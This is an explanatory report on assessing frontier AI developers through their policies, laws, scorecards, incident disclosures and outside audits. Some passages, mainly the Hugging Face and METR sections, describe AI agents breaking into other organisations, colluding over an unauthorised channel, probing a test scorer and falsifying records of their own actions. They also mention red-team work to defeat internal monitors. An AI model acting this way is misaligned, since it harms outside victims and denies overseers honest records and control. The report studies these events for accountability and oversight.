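On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had mitigated the resulting risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on sabotage risks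 for Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground, and it announced the change openly, whereas a dishonest developer could have kept the old text and stretched its meaning.

Anthropic has also reported smaller lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Admissions like these are mildly reassuring, because outsiders would probably not have found out about the lapses otherwise. But Anthropic chose which lapses to report and judged for itself that they posed minimal risk.

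Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share its concerns. This may affect how they judge the developers' motives, but anyone can check whether the commitments changed by comparing the old and new texts.

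### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

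New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Each new model must come with a report covering basics such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final act does not include the outside audits that earlier drafts proposed (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

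The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. They publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used to train a model.

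| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Framework; risk summaries for each new model | Framework; a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary; summary of training content |
| Deadline for reporting incidents to authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
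| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The EU fines cover misleading responses to the European Commission's requests for information, as well as other breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

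These duties make it somewhat riskier for a developer to make false statements, but the American penalties are small. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an analysis for the Legislature. New York also cut both of its maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If skipping a safeguard let such a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $5 million, a single fine would not remove the profit, though bad publicity or fines for several violations might.

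SB 53 also covers a narrow subject. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could comply fully and still handle its customers' private data carelessly.

### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 a few weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its own framework. The framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

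OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

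The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on tests it believes are reasonable substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

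The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. An allegation is weaker evidence than a finding, and this one depends partly on how to read a sentence. But if OpenAI's answer is that its own framework is ambiguous about when safeguards apply, customers should not have been confident that they knew what the company had promised.

The case also shows a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, calls SB 53 a low bar because developers choose their own safety plans and may change them as long as they are honest about it. A developer with a vague plan has less to violate, so SB 53 could make safety plans more truthful but less specific.

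### Whether federal action has changed the state laws

So far, no federal action has overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

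Congress could go further. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of both state laws. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors released a revised outline that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November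 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Federal pressure has had more effect on bills that had not yet passed. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

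### Incidents and how developers disclosed them

Incidents can reveal failures that a developer's own tests missed, but the public will learn little from official records of them. SB 53 generally requires developers to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) entered another organisation's systems and hurt nobody, the developer would often not have to report it. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so readers will not be able to tell which developer had which incident.

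The public therefore depends on developers, victims and journalists for evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law. Their warning, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), relied on facts already in the public record.

Three developers differed in how openly they disclosed other unauthorised actions by AI agents that year. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed an incident only after the press had reported it. OpenAI delayed disclosing an incident involving the Australian Medicare portal.

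Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence of candour of the three, but it came at least three months after the earliest of the tests. That delay would count against Anthropic's integrity if it had known throughout, but would reflect more on its ability to monitor its own models if it found out only in July. Google's confirmation was better than a denial, but a developer that had hoped to keep the incident quiet might have done the same once the story was out. A delay like OpenAI's can be justified while the affected organisation secures its systems, but it is harder to excuse if that organisation does not know either.

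To compare developers fairly, an assessor needs to know when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer told the victim and the public. The time to discovery is mainly evidence of ability, and the time from discovery to disclosure is mainly evidence of integrity.

Counting published incidents can make a careless developer look better than a careful one. Suppose a careful developer has ten incidents, detects eight and publishes all eight, while a careless one has thirty, detects five and publishes two. The careless developer had three times as many incidents but published a quarter as many.

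## How public scorecards grade developers

Scorecards grade every developer against the same list of indicators. Their publishers choose the indicators and gather evidence on each, most of it public, from safety frameworks, system cards, test results and incident reports. This puts in one place the evidence that readers would otherwise have to find in each developer's documents.

The scorecard with the widest scope is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute says it aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies will improve them to protect their reputations.

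### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute looked for companies that had highly ranked models on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026 and were still investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its research ambitions.

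The institute then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the developer identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks |
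| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, safety research |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure of how models should behave, incident reporting, positions on safety laws |

The institute collected evidence, most of it public, until 3 June 2026. It also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely make public, such as whistleblowing rules and outside testers' financial ties to the company. Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

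Seven reviewers, most of them academics in machine learning or AI governance, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, so a company could not get an A just by being better than its rivals. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

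Reviewers who set their own weights can respond to a serious failure that would count for little on a checklist. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on Current Harms, citing reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. With equal weights, xAI's record on incidents would have counted as only one of nine indicators. But reviewers can also apply an indicator unevenly. Several of the nine companies pursued military work, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed it only in Anthropic's case.

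By contrast, the six domains count equally, regardless of how many indicators they contain. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four safety framework indicators would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators about 1.7%.

### The Summer 2026 results

| Developer | Score | Grade | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
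|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
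| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's best grade was for Information Sharing, partly because it was the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its model and a detailed account of how the model should behave. The top-scoring companies got no more than C+ for Risk Assessment. Reviewers objected that no company had run controlled trials of whether the model under review helps people cause harm, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. They also found that safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

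Companies did worst on Existential Safety, where the top grade was D+, according to the table in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. On its web page, the institute writes that no company exceeds C- in this domain, which is consistent with the table because D+ is below C-. The full report includes both the sentence and the table.

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in November 2024, covered six companies. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, announced the July 2025 edition, in which OpenAI took second place. The December 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. By summer 2026, all three scores had fallen slightly, while Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

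The leaders' grades changed too little to show that their conduct got worse, and the institute also changed its assessment between the two editions by adding a reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use. The grades also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' breaches after that, so neither affected the Summer 2026 grades.

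### Why Anthropic's grades do not average 2.66

The full report and the two-page summary both convert letters into numbers on an American grade-point scale, on which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for F. The institute's web page describes a simpler scale, with A at 4.0, B at 3.0 and no pluses or minuses. The simpler scale has no value for a C+ or a B-, so the published table cannot be based on it.

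On the full report's scale, Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference arises because the institute averages the numerical domain scores, not the letters it prints for them. If three reviewers give a company B, B and B-, its domain score is 2.9, between a B- and a B. Printing that score as B- and converting the letter back to 2.7 loses 0.2.

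The institute seems to print the lower letter in such cases. The report doesn't state a rounding rule, but it shows Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+ (2.3), although a B- (2.7) is much closer. If domain scores follow the same rule, Anthropic's letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The other companies also fit this explanation, since all nine have a published score above the average of their letters, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai).

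Rounding down would also explain why OpenAI went from a C+ to a C when its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, but it kept its C. A single reviewer could have changed OpenAI's grade. If five people graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have been about 0.03 higher (1/5 × 1/6), and it would have kept its C+.

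Using the letter grades alone can even put companies in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher, which is practically a tie.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade only how much developers disclose about their models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it.

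One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a point to a developer that names its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explains how websites can opt out. Anthropic scored zero on the next indicator, about the usage data it trains on. Developers earn these points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so one that trained on a great deal of its customers' data could presumably earn the second point by describing its sources accurately.

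The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, scored ten companies. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 and the lowest was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024, above the previous year's top score, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Scores fell partly because the test got harder. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the researchers updated the original indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several more demanding. The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists 13, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. If those four had averaged 20, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for half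 of the 18-point fall.

However, newcomers don't account for the drops in individual companies' scores. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Mistral dropped from 55 to 18. The harder indicators may account for some of these drops, so comparing companies within one edition is safer than comparing scores across years.

### SaferAI's ratings of risk management

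SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates how well developers' safety frameworks would manage risk. It looks at how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for this work.

Under risk analysis, SaferAI looks for paired thresholds. For example, a developer's framework might specify that once a model's success rate on a test of biological weapons knowledge passes a certain level, its safeguards must block at least a certain share of dangerous requests. Without such figures, the developer can decide under pressure that its safeguards are good enough.

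In 2025, SaferAI scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%, and rated none better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI has since revised its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are more useful for understanding its method than for choosing a developer now.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve frameworks with established practice in risk management. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This gives some reason to doubt that low scores simply reflect an unrealistic standard, because a typical developer could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, although it would still be far from a perfect score.

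### Why the scorecards disagree

SaferAI's 2025 ratings and the AI Safety Index of December 2025 have five companies in common. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the five, and they agree on which company is better in eight of the ten possible pairs. The other two pairs involve Meta, which SaferAI rated above Google DeepMind and xAI but the Index rated below both.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Having few solid commitments lowers a company's score more when a scorecard grades only its framework. The AI Safety Index also gives credit for research, which helps explain why Google DeepMind scores better on it.

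The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the scoring. Both assessors also read many of the same company documents, so a misleading document could lead both to the same mistake. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House promises, OpenAI came slightly ahead of Anthropic.

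Even perfectly accurate scorecards could rank developers differently, because transparency, risk management and safety are different things. One developer could publish every detail of a model it had never tested for dangerous capabilities, while another could test thoroughly and keep the results secret. A developer that neither tests nor publishes may still do little harm if its models are weak or few people use them.

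A developer can do better on one measure than on another. Mistral scored 55 for transparency in 2024, only five points below Meta, but by June 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it had signed an international commitment to produce. In the AI Safety Index, Alibaba Cloud failed Risk Assessment, where Meta got a D+, but got a C- on Current Harms, where Meta got a D-. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected, while one reviewer called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety.

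A company choosing a model for a children's app should therefore pay more attention to Current Harms than to the overall score. Someone worried about AI-assisted biological weapons would learn more from Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

### Objections to the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect its views. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A company could reject that policy and still be careful with its own models. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the SB 53 case. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark,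 used the December 2025 results to argue for regulation.

But the institute publishes the evidence it gives reviewers, so a sceptic can check it and assign different grades. Its views on extreme risks also seem to have little effect on the order of the leading companies. When the Existential Safety grade is excluded, the other five average 2.80 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI, 2.14 for Google DeepMind and 1.26 for Meta, and every other company stays below 1. The institute's outlook could still make the grades harsher for every company, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the grades themselves.

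Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who each gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The published comments show some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that employ their former students or fund research in their field. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

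Relying on public evidence also rewards companies that write good documents. The institute concedes that it has difficulty distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice and must assume official reports are truthful. It leaves model-weight security out of its grades because companies disclose so little about it. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), the institute attributed the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

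Chinese companies may be at a particular disadvantage, because binding rules and official standards shape their conduct more than voluntary policies do. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to make comparisons fairer. It still counts participation in voluntary schemes such as the G7's reporting process, although it notes in the grading sheets that Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country.

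The grades also draw on evidence from outside the companies, including independent safety benchmarks and incidents revealed by lawsuits and journalists. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Even with this evidence, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely models perform.

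Answering the institute's survey can raise a company's score, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. If a reviewer gave all ten equal weight, getting an A+ instead of an F on that indicator would raise the overall score by 4.3/60, or about 0.07. That is too little to explain the drop in xAI's score when it skipped the survey for the first time since the index began. The company fell from a D, which requires at least 1.0 if the institute rounds down, to 0.65.

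The answers may matter more as evidence in other domains. Meta, for instance, has not published a whistleblowing policy but described one in the survey. But Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and they received almost the same score. Honest answers can also make a company look worse. OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Companies that didn't answer the survey avoided such admissions.

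### Whether grades change what developers do

No clear case has emerged of a developer changing a practice because of its grade. No developer appears to have published a detailed reply to its Summer 2026 grades either, so the survey answers are the closest thing to a response.

The index may not have caused Meta's rise. The company published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, and reviewers credited it with more testing and a greater willingness to discuss extreme risks. But the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and that Meta's attitude changed after a reshuffle of its leadership. Either could explain the improvement. The four companies with the highest grades all weakened their pledges to pause, the opposite of what the reviewers wanted.

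The rise in transparency scores between 2023 and 2024 is better evidence that grades can have an effect, because the researchers used the same indicators in both years and had hoped that the first results would motivate companies to disclose more. But without a similar group of ungraded companies for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the rise the index caused. After scores fell in 2025, Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

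## Audits with access to inside information

Scorecards depend largely on what developers choose to reveal, and developers reveal very little about how they protect their model weights. An auditor can ask for a developer's security records and check its public reports against them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, wrote the paper at an organisation called AVERI. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, so they stand to gain if developers adopt the idea. The paper says that no audits fully met this definition at the end of 2025. At that time,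 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they tested models far more often than they examined how companies made decisions.

### From a claim to a published finding

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. To audit this claim, the auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. A narrow scope can make a true finding misleading. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot could miss an internal version with fewer restrictions, or a later change to the chatbot's filters. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including its hardware and its decision-making.

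The auditor also needs criteria for judging whether the claim is true. These can come from laws, technical standards or the developer's own policies. In this case, they would have to specify which tests count, and whether it is a breach if testing finishes after staff have started using the model. There are no generally accepted detailed criteria for advanced AI, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results.

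Next, the auditor asks for a list of models, dated test records, release approvals and interviews with the staff involved. Checking every release may take too long, so the auditor takes a sample. If the developer skipped the tests for 10% of its releases, an auditor who checks five at random has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finding nothing wrong. Checking 20 reduces that chance to 12%.

A sample drawn from the developer's list of models will miss any model the developer left off. To find omissions, the auditor can compare the list with records of computing power use, since training a large model takes a great deal of it. Brundage and colleagues think that if the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer.

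The developer sees the draft findings before publication so it can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed, but it should not be able to dictate the conclusions. The full report goes to the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator. The public gets a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair.

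Developers keep changing their models and safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of those conditions stops being true.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year inspection could both produce a report titled "independent audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such audits apart.

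| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem with one system | The company's practice may differ from its documents, and the auditor mostly took its word |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Direct evidence supports the main claims in the areas the auditor examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
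| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The findings are very likely true, and the company has no large secret training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | The findings hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

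At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an example. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But a dishonest developer could have given the same answers, so the checklist is useful mainly to readers who already think the developer is honest.

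An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, for example by repeating some of the company's internal tests and confirming that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a favourable report at this level is better evidence of the company's ability than of its integrity.

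Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is for situations like a treaty between the US and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

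They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. When it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its next review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR explains in each version how the two differ, which helps readers judge whether it changed its opinion for good reasons.

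### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

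METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work over six days at OpenAI's premises.

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. METR was examining an event, so it did not have a safety claim or standard to test, as auditors normally do.

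OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates), chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. It also shared the board's contents, and the investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

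To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is a much better basis for confidence than OpenAI's word alone, but it can't detect communication outside the board. METR did find some communication of that kind, which it judged to be a small minority.

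METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts.

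Several things limited what METR could check:

- The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to request data.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction, but most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out.
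- The transcripts were too long to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them and found these often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident.

Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers who trust METR can therefore tell harmless redactions from serious ones.

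OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits it knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

A customer can learn a lot from the investigation about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI was careful. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not verify OpenAI's separate published report on the incident.

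OpenAI's cooperation still counts in its favour. It let outsiders read raw records of an embarrassing failure, and it gave them more when they said the first set was inadequate. A developer with worse records to hide would have been less likely to do so. But OpenAI chose which subjects the audit covered, and a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI was negligent would need an audit of the subjects it left out.

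### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. An evaluator who is present while a company makes decisions could notice problems that someone visiting once a year would miss, such as a team cutting a safety test short to meet a deadline.

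Little evidence of what followed has been published. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR announced the work on 22 October. It also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

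METR does not link any of this work to the pledges in its summaries, and it had done similar work before the pledges. In March, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. These projects show that both companies will give outsiders temporary access, but not that either has given an evaluator a permanent place or the right to publish without the company's consent.

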